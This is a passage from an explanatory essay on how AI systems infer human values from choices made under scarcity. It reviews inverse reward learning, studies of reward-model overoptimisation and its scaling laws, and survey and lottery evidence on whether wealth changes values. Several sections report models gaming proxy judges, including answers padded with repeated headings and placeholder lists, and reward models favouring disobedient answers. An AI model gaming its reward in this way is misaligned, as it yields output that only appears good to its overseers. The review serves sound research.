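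Observing people in varied conditions could also shrink the set of situations that an AI infers are forbidden from seeing people avoid danger. Qadri and colleagues suggest learning separate limits from each kind of demonstrator and forbidding only what all of them avoid. If people without sick pay never let their balances fall below $1,500 and people with it never go below $300, the AI would forbid only balances under $300. It would still be as cautious as the most secure people it had watched.

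Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour suggest learning from several experts who face different limits, but this works only if the experts all want the same things. Suppose the nurse has a rich neighbour who travels all year. The neighbour's choices show what the nurse would do with money only if their tastes are alike, and the AI can't check that from their purchases because their budgets never overlap. Comparing the nurse's own choices before and after an inheritance avoids this problem, provided the money doesn't change her values.

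### Assuming more about what people can want

Developers can also narrow the possible answers in advance. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that a learner can recover the true reward exactly if that reward depends only on certain known features and no combination of those features could be mistaken for potential shaping or for the cost of the limit. That is why the learner that knew about the edge squares did so well. For A and B, assuming that nobody ever gets tired of travel would be enough to make the AI certain that it was serving A, even when it was serving B.

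Jang, Song and Park (2023), in *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition*, used such an assumption to separate a robot's goal from the limits it respects. Many combinations of goal and limits can explain the same behaviour. In one task, a robot had to carry an object on a tray without tilting it more than 15 degrees. The researchers decided beforehand that the goal could depend only on the tray's position and destination, and had the learner treat the rest of the behaviour as a limit. Across their simulated tasks, the method's success rate in new settings was up to 72% higher than the next best method's.

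The purpose of carrying a tray is easy to identify, but the nurse's thrift could reflect either what she wants or the limits she faces. If somebody decided beforehand that her goals could not include a full savings account, the learner would attribute all her thrift to limits. If they decided that her goals could include one, the learner might treat all of it as something she wanted. Either way, the conclusion would come mostly from the assumption, not from her behaviour.

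Some recent work accepts that several rewards fit the same choices and looks for a sensible way to act despite this. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) looks for rewards that work well despite the ambiguity, and *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) averages all the rewards that fit. But an average can heavily favour one answer. A never tires of travel, so A's utility dominates when it is averaged with B's. An AI that had 10,000 to spend and maximised this average would buy 40 food and 9,960 travel. A would lose about 6 points out of 10,040, while B would lose 110 out of 284.

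A language model's common sense might narrow the answers more easily. In *GIFT*, Amin, Dennler and Bobu (2026) give the example of a robot that watches people keep a coffee cup away from a laptop and learns to avoid laptops. Their method uses a language model to infer what the people were probably trying to do, such as keep liquids away from electronics. The robot then treats new objects according to that purpose. In four simulated tasks with more than 50 unfamiliar objects, this worked better than matching objects by appearance or name.

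A language model would probably also guess that the nurse avoids traffic and has nothing against bicycles. The reason for her thrift is harder to guess, because fear and a dislike of waste are both common reasons to save, and the model learned what is common from people who were mostly short of money.

### Asking people directly

Shoppers reveal preferences only among things they can afford, but a questionnaire can also cover things they can't. A researcher could ask B to choose between 20 food with 180 travel and 100 food with 100 travel, though B can afford neither. B would pick the second and A the first. The raters who produce preference data already answer questions like this. A rater can say that six months off work sounds better than an emergency fund without being able to afford the time off. So the economists' bounds don't apply to preference data in the same way, which is an advantage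 of asking people what they prefer over observing what they buy.

B could also say, "A hundred trips would be plenty." We couldn't have learned that from any purchase at the old prices. But B may not know, because someone who has never had more than 40 units of travel has to guess how the hundredth would feel. The nurse can report that she likes the piano, but if she has never had more than half an hour for it, she can't report how soon her hands would tire.

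People also lose nothing if they answer a hypothetical question wrongly, such as by saying that they would give most of a fortune away or would never stop working. And the questions have to cover the right options. A rater who compares two savings plans for a person with an ordinary salary reveals nothing about what she would want if money were not a limit.

Asking people questions seems most useful for learning why they made past choices. The nurse knows that she avoids cycling because of the traffic, but she is less reliable about what she would enjoy after a century of safe roads. An AI could use her explanation to decide which old habits to stop treating as evidence of what she wants, then offer her a bicycle and see whether she rides it.

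### Choices among free goods

Learning from people's choices only after abundance arrives would not solve everything either. When the nurse has four free hours in the evening, she reads to her daughter for two and plays the piano for two. Because she never has to give up one for the other, an AI that had seen only those evenings would know that two hours of each is enough for her, but not that she values an hour of reading at 5 points and an hour of piano at 3.

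Suppose something then goes wrong and she has only two hours. The AI might give her an hour of each, worth 8 points, when two hours of reading would have been worth 10. It could make this mistake because taking something without having to give anything up shows only that a person would rather have it than not.

Choices under tight limits reveal which things people put first, and choices without limits reveal when they have had enough, so an AI would learn both by observing the nurse on both kinds of evening. It would still need to take her priorities into account in a world of plenty, because some things would stay scarce. Her daughter will be young only once, and the nurse can't spend the same hour both with her and at choir.

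## How reward models behave outside their training data

Choices made under limits fit several different sets of values, and more of these choices would not settle which set is right. A reward model still gives every answer a single score, including answers about lives that no rater has led. Researchers have tested these scores on new prompts, on new subjects, and on answers that another model heavily optimised to score well. None of these experiments involves a world without scarcity, so they bear on the nurse's case only by analogy. Her AI would face all three at once.

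### Scores that rise while quality falls

Suppose an assistant writes a hundred answers to the nurse's question about her savings, and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. Engineers call this best-of-n sampling, with n = 100 in this case. If the scores contain errors, the chosen answer's score is likely to be too high, and the problem grows with the number of answers. Overoptimisation means raising a score so far that the quality it was meant to measure stops improving or gets worse.

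Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human ratings would have cost too much, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the "gold" model, in place of human raters. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, most of which they used to train smaller proxy reward models. They then optimised answers against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

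To measure how far optimisation had moved the assistant from its original behaviour, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If d is the square root of this divergence, the gain in gold score follows one formula for best-of-n sampling and another for reinforcement learning:

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling

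R(d) = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning

The constant α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how soon it starts to fall. If α is 1 and β is 0.25 in the best-of-n formula, the gain in quality peaks at 1 when d is 2, which corresponds to choosing from about 150 answers. The gain drops to 0.75 with 22,000 answers and to zero with 24 million, while the proxy's score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

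Larger proxies and more preference data both delayed the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did barely better than chance. Penalising the assistant for moving away from its original behaviour had much the same effect as stopping training early.

Gao and colleagues considered why quality falls instead of levelling off. In their simple model of random scoring errors, quality still rises, only more slowly. They attribute the fall mainly to answers that lie outside the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, a proxy may learn that longer is better without limit. A proxy could make the same mistake about savings if every client in its training data would have been safer with a larger reserve.

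Some developers skip the reward model and train the assistant directly on preference data, but this doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods, with GPT-4's verdicts as the measure of quality.

All these experiments use another model's scores as the gold standard, so they leave out any gap between what raters choose and what people want. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this gap as a further source of overoptimisation that they didn't measure. This is the source that matters most for the nurse, because a reward model that matched frightened raters perfectly could still serve her badly once she was safe.

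### How far more preference data helps

Developers might hope to solve the problem by collecting more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how much this helps. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and they trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on anything from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the best achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

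√min(ln M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that developers allow. If K is too small, the assistant can't move far enough to use what the comparisons taught. If K is too large for the data, the extra movement mostly exploits errors. Developers should therefore raise K only in proportion to the logarithm of M.

With clean labels, √ln M explained 97 to 99% of the variation in peak quality. It explained about 95% or slightly more when the gold model's choices were random enough to reverse a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy, ln M without the square root fit about equally well. Either way, growth is very slow. Raising M from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, a 500-fold increase, raises √ln M by only 40%. Doubling √ln M from there would take about 8 × 10²¹ comparisons.

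The theory behind the formula also limits what data about one kind of life can do for another. If the quality of possible answers has a standard deviation of σ, the gain is at most

σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM))

The share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question, p, roughly measures how well comparisons carry over from one question to another. With 300,000 comparisons, the limit is 4.2σ if p is one in a hundred and slightly below σ if p is one in a million. If none of the answers that raters compared were relevant to a life of plenty, the gain would be zero however many comparisons there were. That forecast is too pessimistic, because the theory assumes that the quality of one answer gives no information about any other, while real reward models do learn from similar answers.

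In *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, Tang, Chen and He (2026) prove that a reward model's average error in use is at most its typical error in training multiplied by a factor. This factor grows as the cases the model scores diverge from its training data.

Suppose a reward model's typical (root-mean-square) error is 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Questions about people who are secure for life make up 1% of its training data but half of the questions it meets in use. The factor is then

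√(0.5²/0.01 + 0.5²/0.99) ≈ 5

and the average error could be as high as 0.25. If the training data contains no such questions at all, the factor is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee. A few comparisons about secure lives, if developers could get good ones, would therefore be worth far more than the same number of additional comparisons about ordinary ones.

### Accurate judges that train worse models

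Developers commonly test a reward model on comparisons held back from its training. In October 2026, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov showed in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* that this test can be a poor guide to how useful the model will be. They studied generative reward models, which are language models that state in words which of two answers is better. They had these models compare short stories, and their gold standard was a larger model that they had trained on Reddit votes.

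Some of the judges gave a verdict immediately, while others reasoned first. The judges that reasoned agreed with the gold judge more often on stories written by people. Raychev and colleagues then used each judge to train a writing model. In seven of eight matched comparisons, the model trained with the immediate judge reached a higher peak rating from the gold judge. One reasoning judge was also more useful for training at 79.2% accuracy than after further training had raised its accuracy to 82.3%.

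These ratings may not reflect what readers would enjoy. In one of the highly rated runs, 94% of the stories opened with the same line. When Raychev and colleagues asked a different AI judge to compare stories from the two kinds of training, it preferred those trained with the immediate judges in 42 of 80 cases, close to an even split. The two kinds of judge had also learned by different methods, so the result doesn't prove that reasoning is harmful. But it gives developers a reason not to rely on accuracy alone, since a judge's mistakes on ordinary stories may differ from its mistakes on stories written to score highly with it.

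In August 2026, Yang, Guo and colleagues reported a clear case of overoptimisation with written criteria in *Rubric Dropout*. They trained a model on medical questions, with a cheap AI judge marking each answer against a checklist. Every 20 training steps, they tested the model on separate medical questions and had both the cheap judge and a stronger one from a different company mark its answers. Both scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and had fallen to about 28% by step 600, while the cheap judge's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak. By then the science answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and all ran to the maximum length.

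The stronger judge is also an AI, so its score only estimates true quality. Yang and colleagues point out that a constant bias in that judge couldn't make its score fall while the other score rose, though errors that changed with the answers could. The headings and placeholder lists make it more likely that the answers really got worse.

The damage was smaller when a random part of the checklist was left out at each step, so that no single trick always raised the score. With about half the criteria left out, the average late in the science run was 57.4%, compared with 50.4% without the change. The method slows overoptimisation but doesn't stop it, since quality still fell by 16.4 points from its peak, instead of 21.5.

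A checklist for financial advice would probably include a point for recommending an emergency fund. An assistant trained on the checklist would keep earning that point after the nurse no longer needed a fund, until someone deleted the criterion.

### Reward models on unfamiliar subjects

Other experiments are more encouraging. In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) built 69 distribution shifts, in which a reward model trained on one kind of question had to judge answers to another. A model trained on Python programming problems picked the better answer to questions about US history 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Another, trained on easy visual puzzles, was 75% accurate on much harder ones. Larger models did better on extreme shifts like these. If a reward model can generalize from programming to history, generalizing from the nurse's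 present life to a secure one may not be so hard.

But Clymer and colleagues also wrote tests to catch particular mistakes, and the models did much worse on these. In one test, the model was told to follow an instruction even though it would receive $100 for disobeying. Reward models often preferred the disobedient answer. They also tended to prefer answers that repeated common human misconceptions. Larger models were no better on average at avoiding such mistakes.

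Part of the explanation is that the models favored text that was likely given their pretraining. Good answers are usually more predictable than bad ones, so this preference helps on most subjects. Always choosing the likelier answer would have matched the reward model's choices 70% of the time, while the reward model was right only 66% of the time. Clymer and colleagues doubt that this is the whole cause, because models should then have relied on likelihood more when it had worked well in their training data, and the increase was only slight.

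A reward model that gives higher scores to likely text could do especially badly under abundance. People who write about money mostly assume that it can run out, so advice to build up a reserve is a likely reply to a question about savings, perhaps even when the person asking has just explained that her income is secure for life.

More recent tests of transfer have had mixed results. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a small reward model on the labels in one collection of preference data, then used it to label more examples for training a larger one. They also used a method that discourages the larger model from departing from what it had already learned. In one case, the larger model outperformed the smaller one by 0.33 percentage points on new examples from the same collection and by 4.69 points on a second collection, but did 2.61 points worse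 on a third. All three collections concerned helpfulness and were created in a world where time and money are limited.

Reward models also have trouble adjusting to what a particular user wants. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested 24 of them on prompts that conveyed different preferences, and even the best picked the most suitable answer only 49.27% of the time. This matters for the nurse because her AI would have to score the same advice differently after she told it her circumstances had changed.

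### Deep values and surface preferences

Suppose a patient always chooses doctors who explain treatment options carefully, and all of them happen to be family doctors. An assistant could conclude that she wants careful explanations, or that she wants family doctors. The difference will matter when she needs a specialist. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) turned this kind of case into a test.

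The experiment gave a language model up to 40 choices made by one user, in which a moral value and a superficial feature always went together. For example, the user might always prefer an AI that avoids harm and writes formally to one that promotes justice and writes informally. The model then had to predict the user's choice when the pairing was reversed, between an AI that avoids harm and writes informally and one that promotes justice and writes formally. The score is the share of cases in which the model predicts that the user will stick with the value. Random guessing would score 0.5.

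The nine models averaged 0.30, and all scored below 0.5. Showing them more of the user's choices made almost no difference, and larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. Explicitly telling the models to follow the underlying value raised the average only to 0.33. Asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 0.25, possibly because they often focused on the superficial features in their reasoning. Results varied widely by value. The models followed tradition in 51% of cases but did much worse on keeping promises and self-improvement.

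Scarcity ties values to habits in a similar way. Throughout the nurse's career, saving money has gone together with keeping her daughter safe. Abundance would separate the two, because her daughter would be safe however much she had saved. An AI that generalised as these nine models did would be more likely to preserve the habit of saving than to recognise that her daughter's safety no longer depended on it.

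The benchmark measures how language models generalise from examples in a prompt, not how reward models generalise from training, and all the language models tested date from 2025 or earlier. A score of 0.30 doesn't mean 70% of the predictions were wrong, because the user's choices fit both explanations and some people do care about formal writing. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest paying more attention to differences between models than to the scores themselves. But the models continued to favour the superficial feature even after the explicit instruction removed most of the ambiguity about what they should do.

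### Goals that leave something out

A goal can also go wrong by being incomplete, even if everything in it is correct. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study an AI whose goal includes only some of the things people care about. They assume that resources are limited and that the AI always prefers more of each thing its goal includes. They prove that if the AI's changes to the world settle into a final state, everything the goal omits ends up at its lowest possible level. If an omitted thing were still above its minimum, the AI could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to get more of what the goal includes, so the state would not be final.

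Their example is a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing. The total value is the sum of the four amounts, and limited resources mean that their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose that none of the amounts can fall below 0. The best result is 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the system's goal includes only revenue and engagement quality, the system produces about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of about 14.1.

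The system might well seem successful for a while. Suppose it starts with 1 each of revenue and quality and 7 each of diversity and wellbeing, for a total of 16. As the AI shifts resources towards revenue and quality, the total can rise as high as 20 before falling to 14.1, which is worse than at the start.

Suppose abundance raises the limit from 100 to 400. The best total doubles to 40, and the AI's total doubles to 28.3. People are better off, but they still lose 29% of what they could have had. Diversity and wellbeing stay at 0 because a goal that never satiates uses up whatever is available.

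The result could be different if the AI were satisfied with 10 each of revenue and quality. That would use 200 of the 400 and leave enough for 10 each of diversity and wellbeing. The AI would have no reason to either cut or provide them, so the total could be anything from 20 to 40. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem doesn't cover such a goal, because it assumes that the AI always wants more.

| Limit on the sum of squares | Best possible total | Total if the goal never satiates | Total if 10 each is enough |
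|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 14.1 | 14.1 |
| 400 | 40 | 28.3 | 20 to 40 |

These goals lead to the same behavior while the limit is 100, because reaching 10 of each would take 200. Developers who tested the AI only under scarcity would not find out which goal they had given it.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the stronger result that the total can fall below any given level if two conditions hold. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Second, at least one of the things the goal leaves out must be able to fall far enough. In the example, the minimum of 0 prevents this. Abundance might protect some things in a similar way if it guaranteed everyone's health and income and no AI could undo that guarantee. It's harder to see what would guarantee a minimum of friendship or political freedom.

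### Updating the goal

Incomplete goals are less dangerous if people keep changing them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of each thing people care about as the value that a little more of it adds, relative to how much of the limit it uses up. In the example, something at level s has a sensitivity of 1/(2s). At the start, revenue and quality each have a sensitivity of 0.5, while diversity and wellbeing each have a sensitivity of 0.07, so a goal that mentioned revenue and quality would be a good starting goal.

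They prove that if the goal mentions whatever is most sensitive at the time, and the AI wastes nothing, then any sufficiently small improvement by the AI's measure is a real improvement. The guarantee ends when something the goal leaves out becomes as sensitive as the things it mentions, so people have to rewrite the goal before then. If the AI might waste resources, the only way to guarantee that it does no harm is to switch it off immediately.

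People can reach the best outcome if the AI also leaves everything outside its current goal unchanged. Each goal they give it mentions only the most sensitive thing and the least sensitive thing. The AI would first balance revenue, at 1, against wellbeing, at 7. Their squares add up to 50, so it can bring both to 5. With the next goal, it does the same for quality and diversity, and the total of all four reaches 20 in two steps.

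The same method also works when resources are abundant. When the limit rises to 400, all four amounts are at 5 and equally sensitive, so people can start with any two. If they choose revenue and quality, the AI raises each to 13.2 and the total to 36.5. A second goal for revenue and diversity, followed by a third for quality and wellbeing, brings all four amounts to 10 and the total to 40. No goal covers more than two of the four amounts, but people have to keep changing which two.

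Gao and colleagues calculated a similar benefit from collecting new human feedback and retraining the reward model as the assistant changes. If developers divide the same amount of optimisation into k rounds, the paper's formula for reinforcement learning predicts an additional gain of βd ln k. This assumes that α and β stay constant across rounds and that the rounds are not too short. Under abundance, new feedback would have the further advantage of coming from people already living with less scarcity.

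These results support the view that AI should follow standards people can revise, but the conditions are demanding. People must be able to tell what matters most to them at each stage, the AI must change the world slowly enough for them to react, and it must not interfere when they change its goal. Keeping everything else unchanged is also very hard when nobody has a full list of what matters.

### An experiment that would test abundance directly

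Researchers could combine methods from several of these studies to test how reward models handle abundance. They would write a large set of questions, each in two versions. In the ordinary version, the person asking has a normal income and could fall ill. In the secure version, her income, health and safety are guaranteed for life, and machines do her chores. Both versions would have the same two possible answers, such as building an emergency fund or taking six months off to learn the cello. Different raters would judge the two versions, so that nobody felt obliged to be consistent.

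The researchers would then train a reward model only on ordinary versions of the questions. It should train on at least 10,000 comparisons, because Gao and colleagues' models learned almost nothing from fewer than 2,000. The researchers would test it on both versions of 1,000 other questions.

Overall accuracy could be misleading. Suppose most raters change their choice between versions on 300 of the 1,000 questions. A model that predicted every ordinary choice correctly, and gave the same answer whether or not the person was secure, would still be right on 70% of the secure versions. The researchers should count how many of the 300 changes the model also makes, and how often it changes its choice on the other 700 when the raters don't. Training a second model on secure versions as well would show how well the first could have done.

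The experiment also needs a control for unfamiliarity. A third version of each question would add an unfamiliar but irrelevant detail. For example, the person might live on Mars but have the same worries about money and health as people on Earth. If the model did badly on both the Mars version and the secure version, the problem would be unfamiliar settings in general. If it did badly only on the secure version, the problem would be abundance.

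The researchers could then add optimisation by having an assistant write 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 answers to each question, selecting the one the reward model scored highest, and asking new raters to judge it. If quality began to fall at 100 answers for secure people but was still rising at 1,000 for everyone else, developers would know to optimise much less in a richer world.

The main weakness is that most raters would have to imagine being secure. The researchers could partly check this by recruiting people who have been wealthy for years and comparing their judgements on financial questions with the other raters'. Where the groups disagreed, the wealthy group's judgements would be the better guide to life without money worries.

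## Whether people's values change when scarcity and danger ease

If the nurse came into money, she would probably work less, but her values might not change. In the piano example, two more free hours greatly changed how she spent her evenings without changing her values. If security did change her values, what an AI had learned about them today, even perfectly, would gradually become outdated. Nobody has lived under abundance, but many people have become richer or safer, and researchers have followed some of them for decades.

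### Inglehart's two hypotheses

In 1971 the political scientist Ronald Inglehart suggested that growing security was changing what people in rich countries wanted. Inglehart (2008), in *Changing Values among Western Publics from 1970 to 2006*, bases this theory on two hypotheses. The scarcity hypothesis holds that people give priority to their most pressing needs, so they put food and safety first while these are uncertain and care more about belonging, esteem and self-expression once these are secure. The socialisation hypothesis holds that people's basic values largely reflect the conditions they grew up in, so a society's values change mainly as younger generations replace older ones.

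The two hypotheses have different implications for the nurse. Inglehart compares the first to diminishing marginal utility, and thinks virtually everyone wants freedom and autonomy. If the first is right, she already wants what a secure woman wants, and money only changes which wants she attends to first. An AI that knew all her wants could adjust as soon as her income became secure. If the second is right, she might worry about money for the rest of her life, however much she had, while her daughter might never learn to. The AI would then have to treat the two differently, even though they live in the same house.

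To test the theory, Inglehart asked people to choose between national goals. Fighting rising prices and maintaining order counted as "materialist" choices, while free speech and more say at work counted as "post-materialist" ones. In six West European countries in 1970, materialists outnumbered post-materialists by more than 12 to 1 among people aged 65 or over, but post-materialists were slightly ahead among those under 25.

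Inglehart tracked each generation through surveys up to 2006 and found no tendency for people to become more materialist as they aged. Most generations ended up slightly more post-materialist than they had started. Inflation and recessions made every generation more materialist for a while, but each returned to its earlier level when the economy recovered. Materialists had outnumbered post-materialists four to one in Western Europe, but as the oldest generations died, post-materialists came to outnumber them slightly.

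Duch and Taylor (1993), in *Postmaterialism and the Economic Condition*, dispute that childhood conditions shape adult values. In the European surveys they analyzed, economic security in youth had no significant effect on people's later answers. Education explained why younger people scored as more post-materialist, and the only economic conditions that affected answers were those at the time of the interview. If they are right, the nurse's priorities could change as soon as her circumstances did, and her daughter's values would depend more on schooling than on growing up in comfort.

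The questions also measure priorities rather than values. Someone may stop choosing "fighting rising prices" only because prices have stopped rising.

By 2006 the shift had slowed. Europeans born after 1965 were, if anything, slightly less post-materialist than those born in the two decades before. Inglehart blamed stagnant incomes, welfare cuts and youth unemployment, which fits his theory that security changes values. But the same figures would appear if security can change values only so far, and then abundance might change them little more than post-war prosperity already has.

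### Countries that grew richer and further apart

In the World Values Survey, which covers far more of the world, values in 76 countries moved further apart between 1981 and 2022, most of all on tolerance and obedience. If wealth pushed everybody's values in the same direction at the same speed, countries should have become more alike as poorer ones caught up with richer ones.

Income per head in both Canada and Hong Kong rose from about $25,000 in 2000 to about $50,000 in 2020. Over the same period, acceptance of homosexuality, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong. Both moved in the direction Inglehart would expect, but the gap between them grew by half. Other countries moved in opposite directions. Over the survey's lifetime, the share of people who thought it important for children to learn obedience fell from 39% to 18% in Australia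 but rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan.

Countries with similar incomes still tend to have similar values. But neighbouring countries have come to resemble each other more, so wealth alone is a poor guide to how a country's values will change. The changes also don't all go in one direction. In April 2026, a World Values Survey webinar presented evidence that trust in institutions has fallen sharply worldwide, most of all in poor countries and among the young. Trust between people, which Inglehart associates with security, showed no consistent trend.

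### Lottery winners

Rich and poor people differ in education, upbringing and much else besides money. Lotteries avoid this problem because chance decides which players win a fortune and which win very little.

Lottery winners work less. Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, in *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, studied about 200,000 Swedish players and found that winners' yearly earnings fell immediately by about 1.1% of the prize and stayed lower for more than ten years. A prize of about $140,000 reduced a winner's earnings by 5.5% of the sample's average, mostly because they worked shorter hours. Winners were no more likely than others to change their employer or occupation.

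Americans responded more strongly. *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth* (Golosov, Graber and colleagues, 2023) used tax records of state lottery winners from 1999 to 2016. For each extra dollar of unearned income, households earned about 50 cents less. So a household with an extra $10,000 a year would earn about $5,000 less, pay $1,000 less tax on its earnings and spend $6,000 more. Richer households reduced their earnings more. For every $100 of new wealth, those in the top quarter of incomes earned $3.10 less a year, and those in the bottom quarter earned $1.30 less.

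All of this could happen without a change in values. The winners may always have wanted more free time and, like the nurse on her four-hour evening, only now be able to take it. To find out whether values change too, researchers have to ask people about them.

In *Pocketbook Politics* (2024), Brännlund, Cesarini and colleagues surveyed 3,362 Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after their draws, without mentioning lotteries in the survey. They measured each effect in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's answers normally vary. A $100,000 prize changed moral views, such as how far people would excuse various kinds of behaviour, by 0.005 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. They also found no clear effect on trust in other people, belief in hard work, or views about immigration and the environment.

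The only clear change was that winners became more opposed to taxes on wealth, property and inheritance, by 0.044 standard deviations per $100,000 won. Self-interest is enough to explain this. The effect also seemed to fade as winners spent the money, though this could be chance.

Brännlund and colleagues then compared the effects of prize money with the existing differences between richer and poorer people. The table gives both as standard deviations per extra $10,000 of yearly income, with each prize spread over 20 years.

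| Attitude | Difference between richer and poorer people | Effect of lottery money |
|---|---|---|
| Opposition to taxes on capital | 0.035 | 0.073 |
| Opposition to redistribution | 0.062 | −0.002 |
| Belief that hard work brings success | 0.042 | −0.047 |
| Lenient moral views | 0.013 | 0.008 |

For redistribution and hard work, the two columns differ by more than chance would easily explain. An AI that knew only the first column would expect a nurse who became richer to oppose redistribution and believe more in hard work, but the lottery results don't support that expectation. Voting is an even clearer case. Turnout in Swedish national elections rises from about 65% among the poorest to about 95% among the richest, yet winning money didn't make people more likely to vote.

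These results are good evidence about modest gains in wealth. Spread over 20 years, $100,000 comes to about $6,000 a year, which moves a Swedish household up less than 10 percentiles in the income distribution. The margin of error also allows for an effect on moral views of up to about 0.034 standard deviations per $100,000. If effects grow in proportion to the prize, a million dollars could shift moral views by about a third of a standard deviation without contradicting the study.

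The survey covered people who were adults when they won. The socialisation hypothesis predicts that their values would hardly change, so the finding doesn't count against it. The winners' children would be a better test. Brännlund and colleagues found no effect on whether the children voted or stood for office, but voting is very different from thrift or caution.

### A thousand dollars a month

Lottery players choose to play, and most are not poor. A large American trial avoided both problems. A non-profit gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years, and gave 2,000 others $50 a month for comparison.

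Recipients worked slightly fewer hours, earned less and had more leisure. Some commentators concluded that the money had made people unproductive. Fortune's *How a Sam Altman-backed study into guaranteed income was widely misinterpreted* (2024), a commentary by people who run similar schemes, argues that such conclusions rest on stereotypes about the poor and that the money gave people more freedom to do what was best for their families. The trial's data can't settle that argument, because they show the same drop in hours whether someone skips a shift to be with a sick child or out of boredom.

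The trial's results on attitudes are similar to those of the Swedish lotteries. In *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior*, Broockman, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) found no effect on political participation and little on political preferences. Their estimates were precise enough to rule out effects as large as the usual differences between richer and poorer Americans.

However, the payments lasted only three years, and everyone knew when they would stop. A nurse who expects to need her savings in year four has good reason to stay thrifty in year two. The trial eased her shortage of money, but she was still in danger of being poor again after it ended.

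### What scarcity does to attention

Money might also change how well people make choices. In their 2013 book *Scarcity*, the economist Sendhil Mullainathan and the psychologist Eldar Shafir argued that people who have too little concentrate on what they lack, such as money for the next bill, and have less attention left for everything else. In one experiment, they and their colleagues asked shoppers in New Jersey to think about an expensive car repair, which lowered the scores of poorer shoppers on reasoning tests but not those of richer ones. Indian sugar-cane farmers also did worse before the harvest, when they were poor, than after it.

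If this is right, the judgements developers collect from hard-pressed raters misrepresent even what those raters value now. But when O'Donnell and colleagues repeated 20 studies of the psychology of scarcity in 2021, some of the results held up well and others clearly failed to replicate.

In a 2016 study, Carvalho, Meier and Wang randomly assigned low-income Americans to be surveyed shortly before or shortly after payday. People waiting to be paid did no worse on tests of thinking. They were more likely to prefer a smaller sum sooner, but they were no more impatient about when to do a tedious task. If they had become less patient in general, they would presumably have been more impatient about both. They seem to have needed the cash, and an AI that had inferred a general dislike of waiting would have been wrong about them once they were paid.

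### Strict norms and the dangers behind them

The evidence on danger mostly concerns whole societies. In 2011 the psychologist Michele Gelfand and colleagues published a survey of 6,823 people in 33 countries. Countries with a history of invasion, disease, natural disaster, food shortage or crowding tended to have stricter norms and less tolerance for people who broke them. Gelfand argues that groups in danger need to coordinate and that strict rules help them do it.

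With only 33 countries, it is hard to separate the effect of danger from the effects of other differences between countries such as Pakistan and New Zealand. The pandemic offered a better test because a new threat reached nearly every country within months. Andrighetto and colleagues (2024) compared answers from about 30,000 people in 43 countries before the pandemic and early in it. Norms about washing hands became stricter, but norms overall became slightly less strict. So a sudden threat may tighten only the norms relevant to it. The study covered only the first months of the pandemic, so it could have missed slower effects.

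It is less clear what happens once a danger has passed. Gelfand found that how densely people lived in 1500 is associated with strictness today, which suggests that norms can outlast their causes by centuries. In the generations that Inglehart followed, however, people's priorities recovered fairly quickly after recessions. Both could be true if short scares change people's priorities while long-lasting danger shapes schools, laws and religion. A country's rules about obedience would then survive long after obedience stopped being useful, and an AI that learned from its citizens would learn those rules too.

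### An attempt to forecast values without scarcity

Ghenis (2026), in *Can Language Models Forecast Human Value Evolution?*, addresses abundance more directly than anyone else in this literature. Ghenis proposes treating alignment partly as forecasting, and asking what people would value once material limits were gone. Like other idealised targets, this one depends on a hypothetical version of people, but Ghenis hopes to find that version in data.

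The data come from the General Social Survey, which has recorded Americans' opinions since 1972. In *AI-Augmented Surveys*, Kim and Lee (2023) trained language models on the answers of 68,846 people, and the models were good at filling in missing answers. Predicting answers that nobody has yet given is harder.

In Ghenis's first test, a model was given figures up to 2010 and predicted the 2024 results for 16 questions. Its average error was 6.4 percentage points, compared with 9.2 for assuming that nothing would change. This may overstate the model's ability to forecast, since its training data ran to 2021 and could have included most of the trends.

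A cleaner test used GPT-4o, whose training data ended before the 2024 survey. The share of Americans who saw nothing wrong with same-sex relations had risen from 11% in 1973 to 62% in 2021. GPT-4o predicted 69% for 2024, with a 90% range of 66 to 72%, but the actual figure was 55%. Ranges meant to contain the true result 90% of the time, whether from language models or simpler methods, did so only about 40 to 50% of the time.

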